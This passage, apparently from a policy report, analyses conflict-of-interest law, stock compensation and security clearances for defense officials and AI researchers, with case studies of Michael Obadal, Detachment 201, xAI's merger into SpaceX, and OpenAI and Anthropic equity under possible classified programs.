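An official with a larger stake can ask for a waiver. Before she acts, the person who appointed her must decide in writing that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. The test is easier to meet for temporary members of federal advisory committees, because the appointing official only has to find that the government's need for them outweighs the conflict. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, but the agency can withhold classified details.

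Section 209 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an official to accept outside pay for her government work, or for a company to provide it. For example, Anduril could not top up the Army salary of one of its former engineers. The law does let officials stay in a former employer's genuine pension or stock bonus plan. It also exempts "special government employees," temporary or part-time staff expected to work no more than 130 days a year.

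### Selling the stock

An official can end most of these conflicts by selling her stock, but the tax bill can be large. Section 1043 of the tax code, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, lets her postpone the tax. She first needs a certificate of divestiture, usually from the director of the Office of Government Ethics, stating that she has to sell. She has 60 days after the sale to put the money into Treasury securities or an approved diversified fund.

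Suppose an early employee paid $30,000 for shares now worth $1 million. If she sold them without a certificate, she would owe about $231,000 in federal tax at the top rate for long-term gains. With one, she could move the whole $1 million into a fund and owe nothing until she sold the fund. If she reinvested only $700,000, she would owe tax now on the other $300,000.

Section 1043 helps less with startup stock than it appears to, because it postpones only capital gains tax. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, gives the example of a Commerce Department employee who has to sell shares he got through options. His gain counts as ordinary income, so he can't get a certificate of divestiture. In *Certificates of Divestiture and Capital Gains* (1999), the Office of Government Ethics refused a certificate on similar grounds. RSUs have the same problem, since the shares count as wages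 on delivery and only later growth can be a capital gain. Special government employees can't use section 1043.

| What she holds when she resigns to join the government | What happens to it | Can she postpone the tax? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unvested RSUs or options | She usually loses them | No tax to postpone |
| Vested options | She exercises them and sells, or stays out of the company's business | Usually not |
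| Shares in a listed company | She sells them, or keeps a small amount under the exemption | Yes, on capital gains |
| Shares in a private company | She stays out of the company's business until she finds a buyer the company accepts | Yes, on capital gains |
| RSUs that have met their time condition but still need a listing or sale of the company | She gives them up, or stays out of the company's business | No |

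### Michael Obadal and his Anduril stock

Michael Obadal's holdings fit the last row. He retired from the Army in 2023 and became a senior director at Anduril. In 2025 President Trump nominated him as under secretary of the Army, a post that people often compare to that of a chief operating officer, according to The Intercept (2025).

In his April 2025 ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), Obadal said he would resign from Anduril and forfeit his unvested RSUs. He would keep his vested RSUs, which he valued at between $250,000 and $500,000 and expected to convert into stock if Anduril was sold or went public. He would stay out of any particular matter affecting Anduril unless he got a waiver.

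Section 208 allows an official to keep stock and step aside in this way, but Senator Elizabeth Warren thought this was not enough for this job. In a letter the day before his confirmation hearing, Warren (2025) pointed out that the Army signs more than 100,000 contracts a year and that Anduril had just taken over a headset program worth up to $22 billion. Someone running the whole organization could easily affect Anduril by accident, and could also shape policies that helped the company without working on a "particular matter." She quoted the ethics office's advice that "divestiture is strongly preferred" over recusal.

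Warren asked him to sell his Anduril equity and his shares in other large contractors. She also wanted him to recuse himself from matters involving his former employers for four years, and to promise not to lobby the Pentagon or work for Army contractors for four years after leaving office.

Her point about broad policy is hard to answer, because officials don't have to recuse themselves from decisions the law doesn't cover. But selling would have been difficult for Obadal. Unless Anduril helped him find a buyer, he could only give up the RSUs. A rule that makes people surrender private stock would deter some of the engineers the Army most wants to hire.

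Other senators pressed Obadal about the stock at the May 8 hearing, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Press Army Under Secretary Nom Obadal On Retaining His Equity*. He relied on recusal until August, when he asked to revise the agreement so that he would hold no Anduril stock. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 in September, and he took office on September 22 (Minadeo, 2025, *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*). A promise to give up stock can become more expensive with delay. Anduril's valuation had more than doubled in June, so if his estimate used the earlier price, the RSUs may have been worth between $500,000 and $1 million when he agreed to give them up.

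Although he gave up the stock, a 2022 defense law still requires him to stay out of contracts and other specific matters involving Anduril for two years after resigning from the company, unless the department authorizes him to take part. The Army signed its $20 billion agreement with Anduril in March 2026, six months into that period. Without an authorization, the Army's second-ranking civilian could not work on one of its largest technology deals, even though he knew the supplier better than almost anyone else there.

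In June 2026, Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of stock in another contractor, SpaceX, on the day it went public (Levinthal 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). SpaceX has no Army contracts but does billions of dollars of business with the rest of the Pentagon. An Army spokesman told NOTUS that the holding was well below the exemption limit and that Obadal had had no dealings with the company (*An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor*). This is a much weaker case of a conflict of interest than his Anduril stake, because the amount was small and he could sell the shares on any trading day.

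### A $24 million gain at the Pentagon

Emil Michael's case involved far more money. As under secretary for research and engineering, he manages the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. Disclosures made public in 2026 showed that he gained $24 million by selling private xAI stock, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* He sold the stock after xAI had won a defense deal. His stake had a stated value of about $1 million when he took office.

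The rise is probably smaller than those two figures suggest. Officials report assets in broad ranges and can list a private company's stock at an old valuation. xAI's valuation did not rise anywhere near 24-fold in that time.

The Pentagon said Michael had followed the rules. Under section 208, that depends on whether he took part in matters affecting xAI before he sold his stock and, if so, whether he had a waiver. The law does not limit how much an official may earn from stock, so the size of his gain doesn't show whether he complied. If he stayed out of xAI's business, the department went without its research chief's judgment on one of the main suppliers in his field. A waiver would have required someone to conclude that a stake that turned out to be worth more than $20 million was unlikely to influence him.

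### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab and former chief research officer of OpenAI. They would work part-time as senior advisers on "targeted projects" and keep their civilian jobs.

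Part-time reservists usually count as special government employees while they are on duty for training. Section 209 therefore doesn't stop their companies from paying them, and their stock can keep vesting. Section 208 still applies, and it treats their employers' interests as their own. The Office of Government Ethics says this is true even if the position is unpaid. An executive who sold every share would therefore still have a conflict until he left his job.

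The Army did not require the officers to recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). A spokesman told reporters that the four were "not making acquisition decisions" and were not senior decision-makers. He added that the Army had no interest in favoring any company. Another Army official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Army would try to prevent conflicts of interest between the officers and their employers.

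The spokesman's answer covers only part of the law, since section 208 also bars advice and recommendations. Whether an officer breaks it depends on his assignment. Sankar could safely advise the Army on recruiting programmers, but advice on which software to buy for analyzing intelligence would concern a market in which Palantir competes. The Army had not explained in detail what the officers would do, so outsiders could not tell which kind of advice they were giving.

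The officers may also learn what the Army plans to buy before their companies' competitors do. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, raised this concern when it asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to the news-summary site Briefly. Recusal doesn't help much, because an executive still knows the Army's plans when he returns to his company.

The Army expanded the unit anyway. In June 2026 it commissioned three more people, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer and a managing director of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures, The Next Web reported. A venture capitalist may have stakes in dozens of startups, and so many more potential conflicts to track than an executive with stock in one company.

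Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary who launched the unit, later moved from government to industry, joining OpenAI two months after resigning from the Pentagon, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). Section 208 would have required him to stay out of matters affecting OpenAI once he began negotiating for a job there, even before he owned any of its stock.

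### In-Q-Tel's staff investments

In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed fund that invested early in Palantir, spends public money on startups whose products might help intelligence agencies. But it is an independent nonprofit that works under an annual contract, as Smith (2014), a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, explained to the National Academies. Its staff are therefore not federal employees, so sections 208 and 209 do not apply to them.

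In-Q-Tel's employees can share in the gains from its investments. Under the plan it adopted in its early years, they received a salary, plus a bonus that depended on how well In-Q-Tel met the government's needs. In-Q-Tel also invested a set portion of their pay in the same startups it funded. If In-Q-Tel put $2 million into a company and the employees' pool added $100,000, a tenfold rise in the stock would earn the pool $900,000.

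If everyone has to invest, employees can't put their own money only into the most promising startups and leave the rest to taxpayers, as they could if they chose their investments. They also lose money on bad investments. But the CIA may need a small company that makes an excellent sensor for a few hundred spies and will never grow, while the investment pool would gain more from a company with a large commercial market. The bonus for meeting government needs encourages staff to back the sensor company, but it is capped, unlike the potential gain from a successful startup's stock.

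In-Q-Tel's choices can also raise the value of its staff's holdings, because other investors treat its backing as an endorsement. Fortune (2025) estimated from tax filings that In-Q-Tel had invested at least $1.8 billion, and found that it had backed 32 of the 100 fastest-growing defense startups in an annual index.

The best-known reporting on In-Q-Tel's conflicts of interest is a 2016 Wall Street Journal report, which found that nearly half of its 11 trustees had connections to companies it had invested in, as summarized in Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*. In its defense, In-Q-Tel has pointed to its disclosure and recusal rules and argued that it needs people who know the startup market well. Such people nearly always have investments of their own. That is a fair argument for having them on the board, but some of the companies In-Q-Tel backs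 are secret, so the public can't check whether trustees recused themselves when they should have.

Critics of Ramo-Wooldridge made a similar complaint, that it was a private adviser whose owners could profit from its advice. In-Q-Tel's arrangement has lasted much longer, perhaps because its investments are small and a startup it rejects can find money elsewhere.

### Unvested stock and the Tech Force ruling

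The government has recently made it easier for some employees to keep their stock. Tech Force, a program that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in 2025, brings in technology workers for a year or two. Partner companies, including Anduril, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, lend managers to the program. These managers take unpaid leave and return to their companies afterward. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said that making them forfeit unvested stock was "unworkable" (Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*).

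OPM asked the Justice Department whether stock that vested during government service would count as illegal outside pay. The department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that it generally would not. The test is whether "an intentional, direct link" connects the pay to the government work. The department looked at six factors, including the company's relationship with the agency, the company's reasons for paying, and whether people on other kinds of leave get the same benefit.

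In its example, a large listed company grants an employee RSUs in December 2024 that vest quarterly over three years. She starts a 12-month government job in January 2026. If the grant was worth $720,000, about $240,000 would vest while she was an official, more than any salary on the general federal pay scale. The department considered this lawful because the company had fixed the amount and the schedule before anyone discussed the government job. A new grant during her service could be illegal, and so could a special award shortly before or after the company nominated her. The department would treat ordinary time-vested options in much the same way.

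The ruling fits some of the partner companies poorly. The department assumed that the company had many kinds of customers, and warned that a contract with the employee's agency could be a problem if it supplied much of the company's revenue. Palantir, however, gets more than half of its revenue from governments. The department also declined to consider RSUs at startups, where pay policies are less settled, so the ruling gives Anduril's staff little assurance.

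The opinion also assumes that Tech Force members will stay out of any matter affecting their company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that this would work for people who help agencies adopt AI. He told Nextgov/FCW that giving advice on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Kupor would not rule out conflicts of interest.

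### If AI researchers became federal employees

Suppose the government set up its own laboratory for classified AI work and hired a researcher with $5 million of unvested stock in a private AI company. If she resigned from the company, she would probably lose the stock. If she took leave instead, she would need a new legal opinion, because the Tech Force ruling does not cover startups.

Even if she kept the stock, section 208 would bar her from much of the work. She could not test her old company's model for dangerous abilities, help choose between it and a rival's, or advise on a contract with either company if the outcome would affect her old company. A safety rule for the few companies that train such models would probably count as a particular matter too, since it would apply to a small, identifiable group. A waiver would be difficult to justify because an official could hardly find $5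 million in stock too small to matter.

The laboratory could hire her part-time as a special government employee. Her company could then keep paying her, but the section 208 problem would remain. The laboratory could also recruit people who had already sold their stock, or offer recruits enough cash to replace what they gave up, though Congress would probably have to lift the usual salary limits to allow such pay. If she worked for a contractor instead, she could keep her stock and do the research, while federal employees without a stake in the company decided what to buy.

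## xAI inside SpaceX: AI researchers with stock in a cleared contractor

xAI's researchers came to work for a cleared contractor on February 2, 2026, when SpaceX bought their company. xAI trains Grok, a family of general-purpose AI models. The merger turned its researchers' private xAI stock into stock in SpaceX, which holds facility clearances, and that stock began trading publicly in June. Google also trains such models and does classified work, but its shares have traded publicly since 2004. xAI is therefore the closest existing case of AI researchers bringing startup stock into a military contractor.

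### How xAI stock became SpaceX stock

Under the merger terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each right to an xAI share became a right to 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Options kept their original vesting terms, and unvested RSUs became unvested SpaceX RSUs. Strike prices rose in proportion, so the merger did not change what a researcher would pay to exercise all her options.

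People with vested options or RSUs could take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share instead. On the day of the merger, Wang (2026) reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* that "some xAI executives" would have this choice. According to the prospectus, everyone with vested awards had it. Nobody could take cash for unvested stock.

Suppose a researcher had 10,000 xAI RSUs, of which 4,000 had vested. For simplicity, none of the others vest during the year.

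| Step | 4,000 vested RSUs | 6,000 unvested RSUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash offer, February | $301,840 | None |
| Conversion at 0.1433 | 573.2 SpaceX shares | 859.8 SpaceX RSUs |
| Five-for-one split, May | 2,866 shares | 4,299 RSUs |
| Value at the IPO price of $135, June | $386,910 | $580,365 |
| Value at $114.92, August 6 | $329,361 | $494,041 |

Keeping her vested stock would have left her about $85,000 better off at the IPO price than taking the cash. The two choices were worth the same at a SpaceX share price of $105.32. But the cash came months before the lock-up let most employees sell any shares, and it did not depend on the IPO succeeding. She had to stay at SpaceX to get the value of the 4,299 unvested RSUs.

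SpaceX paid xAI's shareholders nearly all in stock. It issued about 2.2 billion split-adjusted shares, worth more than $230 billion at the merger price, and paid $2.9 billion in cash, most of it to current and former employees.

The cash also affected the tax treatment for people who already owned xAI shares. One kind of tax-free merger requires the buyer to pay only in its own voting stock. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), SpaceX probably did not attempt this, because every shareholder could lose the tax-free treatment if the tax authorities treated even one xAI employee as bought out for cash. A different structure, the reverse triangular merger, could still have made the exchange tax-free. None of this applied to RSUs that had not yet delivered shares, since those count as wages on delivery.

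### xAI's foreign investors

The merger also gave SpaceX new foreign shareholders. One was Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company that had invested in xAI shortly before. TaxProf Blog suggested that Humain may have expected the deal.

xAI's investors had held several series of preferred stock, and the merger converted all of it into ordinary SpaceX shares. This probably made foreign stakes less likely to appear on SpaceX's FOCI form, which asks about 5 percent holdings in each class of stock. After the merger, 5 percent of SpaceX's Class A stock was about 144 million shares, worth some $15 billion at the merger price.

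There is no public account of what SpaceX told the security agency about xAI's investors, or of whether the agency asked for any remedy.

### Grok on classified networks

Three weeks after the merger, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems, and the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards.

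Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the decision in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Warren (2026) cited Grok's antisemitic output, its advice on committing murders, and concerns that the National Security Agency and other agencies had reportedly raised. At the time, in mid-March, the Pentagon had "onboarded" Grok but was not yet using it in a classified setting, according to Claw Times, a news site repeating a TechCrunch report.

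On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX and seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

A company can put a model on a classified network without getting clearances for the researchers who built it. Researchers can train Grok in an ordinary data center without classified data, and cleared engineers can then copy the finished model onto the government's machines. If an intelligence analyst gets a bad answer, the cleared engineers can examine it, but they can't show a classified example to an uncleared researcher. They would have to describe the fault in unclassified terms or fix it themselves. Anyone who trained the model further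 on classified data would also need a clearance.

### Which AI staff need clearances

Job postings are the best public evidence of how SpaceX divides this work. They show that the company has wanted cleared AI engineers and offered them stock.

xAI began looking before the merger. xAI's *Mission Manager* (2025), a posting from July 2025, sought someone with a Top Secret clearance to work with government customers, offered equity, and ruled out sponsorship for an H-1B work visa. After the merger, SpaceX's *Member of Technical Staff, Special Programs* advertised for engineers to connect Grok to government systems. They could start before their Top Secret clearance arrived, but SpaceX could change or end their employment if they failed to get it.

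Two other postings come closer to model development. For *Member of Technical Staff, Government*, SpaceX sought engineers with an active Top Secret clearance to work on "Starshield AI," named after its military satellite service. Their work would include fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular use. For *Member Of Technical Staff*, SpaceXAI, as the AI unit was called after the merger, sought an infrastructure engineer for its "US Government Team" to run computer clusters for training and using models, including in classified cloud systems.

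The AI unit also has technical jobs that don't require clearances. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* described a new "non-cleared civilian team" that would adapt Grok for civilian agencies. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on June 25, advertised a research job stabilizing the training of large language models and developing new techniques. It listed no clearance or citizenship requirement, accepted foreign degrees and allowed remote work.

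| Job | Clearance | Base salary | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission manager, xAI | Top Secret | $150,000 to $350,000 | Yes |
| Special programs engineer, SpaceX | Top Secret, which may come after hiring | $150,000 to $350,000 | Possible, in stock or options |
| Government infrastructure engineer, SpaceXAI | Active Top Secret | $180,000 to $440,000 | Yes |
| Model researcher, SpaceXAI | None listed | $324,000 to $396,000 | Not mentioned |

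xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an April posting for a research job in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training, offered the highest advertised salary, up to $600,000 plus equity. A researcher who could take that job would have little financial reason to move to the government team.

SpaceX may not have filled every job it posted. It is also hard to tell from job titles who does research, because SpaceX calls almost everyone in the AI unit a "member of technical staff." Fine-tuning a model on a classified network could be serious research or the adjustment of a finished product for one customer.

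SpaceX's own clearance does not establish that xAI is cleared. The prospectus says that "certain" employees need clearances but does not identify their part of the business. The NISPOM rule treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, and each needs its own determination to access classified information. Musk said in May that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company, but the June research posting still named X.AI LLC as the employer. SpaceX advertised some of the cleared jobs in its own name, so it may have avoided the need for a separate xAI determination by employing those people directly.

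The public record does not show whether the research offices are physically separate from cleared facilities. The cleared engineers' job descriptions include working closely with research teams, so the two groups evidently talk. They could do so lawfully as long as they did not discuss classified information.

### Foreign researchers

Joining SpaceX also exposed the AI unit to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are export rules on rockets and weapons. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export under ITAR, even inside the United States. The rules treat green card holders, refugees and people with asylum like citizens for this purpose. Sharing the data with other foreigners requires government authorization.

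The condition also appears in jobs that have little to do with rockets, including SpaceXAI's *Sr. Security Engineer* and a recruiting job at SpaceXSI, as the unit was later called. SpaceX may apply it to people who use shared computer systems or handle information from the rocket business. The June research job did not include it.

The ITAR rule is looser than the clearance rule. A Chinese citizen with a green card could handle rocket data but could not get a Top Secret clearance. A colleague on an H-1B visa would need authorization to see the same data, but could train Grok on public text without that authorization or a clearance. Both employees could hold SpaceX stock.

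These postings suggest that SpaceX sorts foreign researchers by job and keeps some research open to them. They don't show whether anyone had to change jobs after the merger, and SpaceX has not published how many of its AI researchers are foreign nationals.

### Who left xAI

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders. All of them had left by mid-June 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported in *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026). Four left before the merger and seven in the four and a half months after it.

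| Co-founder | Departure | Stated or reported reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyle Kosic | 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Moved to another AI startup |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started an investment firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | February 9, 2026 | No grievance stated |
| Jimmy Ba | February 10, 2026 | Publicly friendly, with reports of tension over Grok's performance |
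| Guodong Zhang | March 12, 2026 | None stated |
| The other four | By mid-June 2026 | Various or unstated |

Wu had led the reasoning team, and Ba had led research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). At least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks. SatNews (2026) linked Ba's exit to demands for better models as Musk tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported a clash between xAI's academic habits and SpaceX's intensity.

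Musk reorganized the company into four product groups on February 11. A month later, as Zhang left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

xAI had about 200 researchers in late 2025, and the 50 or more researchers and engineers who left between February and May made a large dent in that number. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit*, which relays The Information's reporting, cites extreme overwork as a likely cause. Meta had hired at least 11 of them, Thinking Machines Lab at least seven and Anthropic at least two.

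Some departures were involuntary. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). According to TechNews, Kim says he warned that Grok could incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In November 2026, SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

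### Whether stock held them or freed them

The people who left by May can't have relied on selling shares on the stock market, because SpaceX had not yet listed. The merger's cash offer could have given them enough money to leave. Wu and Ba resigned about a week after it, and $2.4 billion went to current and former xAI employees. Split among 5,000 people, that would be about $480,000 each, though the early staff probably received far more. SpaceX has not published who took the cash, so outsiders can't check whether the people who left did.

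Other causes are at least as plausible. Musk was replacing the company's leaders and reorganizing it, staff were exhausted, and rivals were offering large pay packages. A rival can also offset the unvested stock an employee would forfeit by granting an equal amount of its own. Meta's stock was already easy to sell, which made its offers more valuable to someone waiting for the SpaceX IPO.

Some evidence suggests that unvested stock failed to keep people even before the merger. SpaceX's accounts show that about 42 million shares of restricted stock were cancelled in 2025. Employees receive such stock at once but can lose it by leaving before it vests. The shares were worth almost nothing when granted, so they were probably xAI founders' stock from 2023. They would have been worth $5.7 billion at the IPO price, though nobody knew in 2025 what that price would be. The accounts do not identify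 the holders, but if they were Szegedy, Babuschkin and other early staff who resigned, they left even though it meant giving up potentially very valuable stock.

After SpaceX listed, a researcher could see each day what her unvested RSUs were worth, which gave her a stronger reason to stay. She could also start selling her vested shares in August, which made it easier to leave. Too little is public about voluntary departures since then to tell which effect was larger, and the November layoffs aren't evidence either way because those employees didn't choose to leave. The departures that matter most to the government are those of the cleared engineers who keep Grok running on classified networks, and SpaceX has not published how many of them have left.

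## OpenAI and Anthropic: what classified work would mean for researchers' equity

OpenAI and Anthropic give their staff far more stock than the defense companies do. A few OpenAI researchers already have both that stock and a security clearance. In January 2025 the company said that its cleared researchers would advise the Energy Department's national laboratories on using its models for nuclear security, and it announced no special pay terms for them. If the government moved a large part of frontier research into secret programs, hundreds of people could be in the same position.

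### What researchers own

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its staff held options on 1.77 billion shares and RSUs for another 1.03 billion. At the IPO price, this equity was worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The options had an average strike price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), so exercising all of them would cost staff about $5.2 billion.

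Early hires have much more equity than recent ones, so the average doesn't show what a typical researcher holds. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, estimates that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. These figures come from models, but if Hill.com is roughly right, a $10 million holding is ordinary at Anthropic.

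OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 but had announced no listing date by August, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. Its staff still depended on the company to arrange share sales. In August, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier tenders of $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic together had cashed out $14 billion by mid-June 2026 (Wilson, *AI liquidity*, 2026).

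Employees at both companies could have sold more shares than they did. OpenAI had authorized up to $10.3 billion of sales in October 2025, and Anthropic's staff sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy. Some employees probably expected a higher price after a public listing.

| Company | Stock per employee | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
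| Palantir | About $154,000 | Accounting cost of one year's stock pay, 2025 |
| OpenAI | About $1.5 million | The same, as The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 |
| Anduril | Up to about $170,000 | Stock that staff could sell in the autumn 2026 tender |
| Anthropic | About $43.9 million | All outstanding options and RSUs at the IPO price |

Only the Palantir and OpenAI figures are directly comparable, and OpenAI's is about ten times as large. The comparison between SpaceX and Anthropic is rougher. Excluding Musk's share, SpaceX's options had a paper gain of about $11 billion at the end of 2025, while Anthropic's had a gain of about $142 billion at its IPO price.

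Competition for a small number of researchers explains part of the difference. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Few researchers get offers that large, but a government program that wanted to hire those few would be bidding against such offers.

### Proposals for secret research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a secret program in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thought the government might work with the AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or bring them into a joint venture with cloud-computing providers,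 without necessarily nationalizing them. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site after strict vetting.

Aschenbrenner did not work out what would happen to researchers' stock, and the two arrangements he describes would affect it differently. One is modeled on defense contractors like Lockheed, whose engineers keep any Lockheed stock they own. The other is a joint venture of several AI companies, where a researcher with Anthropic shares might work on improving a model that also belonged to OpenAI. Her gain would depend more on her old employer's share of the project than on the project's success, and the partners would have to decide whether to give her a stake in the venture.

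In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AGI. It wanted Congress to authorize long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Researchers would presumably have stayed with their employers and kept their stock, but the commission did not discuss either.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a Pentagon contract that gives everyone working on the leading company's models two months to get a security clearance. Most succeed, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety concerns lose their roles or their jobs. The story leaves out that a real employee who lost her job this way would normally also lose her unvested stock.

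The Genesis Mission, the government's large project of 2025, has no such deadline. That November, Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with advanced AI models. His executive order called for rules on who would own and license the resulting inventions, but had no provision for researchers' pay or stock. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 24 organizations that signed cooperation agreements the next month.

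The latest proposal came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications. In December 2026 it was considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It also wanted to see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters described no provision for pay.

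If researchers stay with their employers, planners can reasonably leave pay to the companies, as the clearance rules do. Anyone who wants to move researchers to a new organization needs a plan for the stock they would leave behind.

### One researcher and three employers

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company earns a salary of $500,000 and has $10 million of RSUs that will vest evenly over four years. If the share price doesn't change, she makes $3 million a year. The government wants her for a four-year classified project. It could contract with her company, hire her through a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), or make her a civil servant. An FFRDC is a privately run, usually nonprofit body that works for a government sponsor. Nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs.

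The salaries in this example are invented, though $250,000 is close to the most that special federal hiring programs usually allow.

| | Cleared unit in her company | FFRDC or national laboratory | Federal employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $500,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Her $10 million of RSUs | Keep vesting | Lost if she resigns | Lost if she resigns |
| Cash needed to match her old pay for four years | None | $10.8 million | $11 million |
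| Who would pay for the stock or its replacement | Shareholders, and the agency within the limits of the contract | The sponsoring agency | The agency, if Congress allowed it |

A researcher who joins her company's cleared unit keeps the same employer but does different work. If the 2026 federal pay cap is close to the earlier estimate, a cost-type contract would reimburse about $694,000 of her $3 million a year, and the company would cover the other $2.3 million. For 100 such researchers, the company's share would be about $230 million a year. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and at that rate it takes in $230 million in less than two days. Under a commercial contract, the agency would pay an agreed price, so this calculation would not be needed. The researcher's main financial risk is that the government refuses her clearance and her company has no other job for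 her.

If she resigned to join a national laboratory, it could not give her stock. Replacing what she lost would cost the sponsoring agency $2.7 million a year on top of her salary, or $270 million a year for 100 people like her. That is affordable next to Los Alamos's budget of about $5 billion a year, but the agency would have to make an exception to the pay cap. The laboratory's existing scientists might also object to working beside newcomers who earned ten times as much.

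A cash payment set on the day she moved would not fully replace the stock either. If the share price tripled over the next four years, her old RSUs would have been worth up to $30 million. Federal cost rules forbid the laboratory from billing the government for a bonus tied to that price.

Her company could instead lend her to the laboratory and let her stock vest while she was there. She would not be a federal employee, so the criminal ban on outside pay for officials would not apply. But federal rules expect an FFRDC to be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts of interest. The laboratory could let her improve a simulation of nuclear materials. It would have good reason to keep her away from a test comparing her company's model with a competitor's, even though it might need her most for that work.

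Federal employment is the hardest of the three because of the ban on outside pay and the conflict-of-interest law. If a researcher took a year or two of leave from Anthropic, which is now publicly listed, her case would be closer to the one the Justice Department approved in its Tech Force ruling. That ruling did not cover private companies like OpenAI.

The company could also deliver all her stock before she started. Boeing had paid lump sums to five employees who were leaving for lower-paid government jobs, and in *Crandon v. United States* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the ban on outside pay does not cover payments a company makes before the person becomes an official. Anthropic could vest her $10 million early, and she could sell the shares before her first day. She would owe income tax on all of it at once. Under ethics regulations, such an unusual payment can also keep her out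 of matters involving her old employer for two years.

In that version, Anthropic's shareholders would pay $10 million for a researcher who no longer worked at the company. They might accept this for two or three people, to have experienced staff in government, but probably not for 100, which would cost $1 billion.

### Foreign colleagues

A cleared unit would exclude many of the people who build the models. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those with Chinese degrees may no longer be Chinese citizens, and the sample includes professors. No comparable public count exists for OpenAI or Anthropic.

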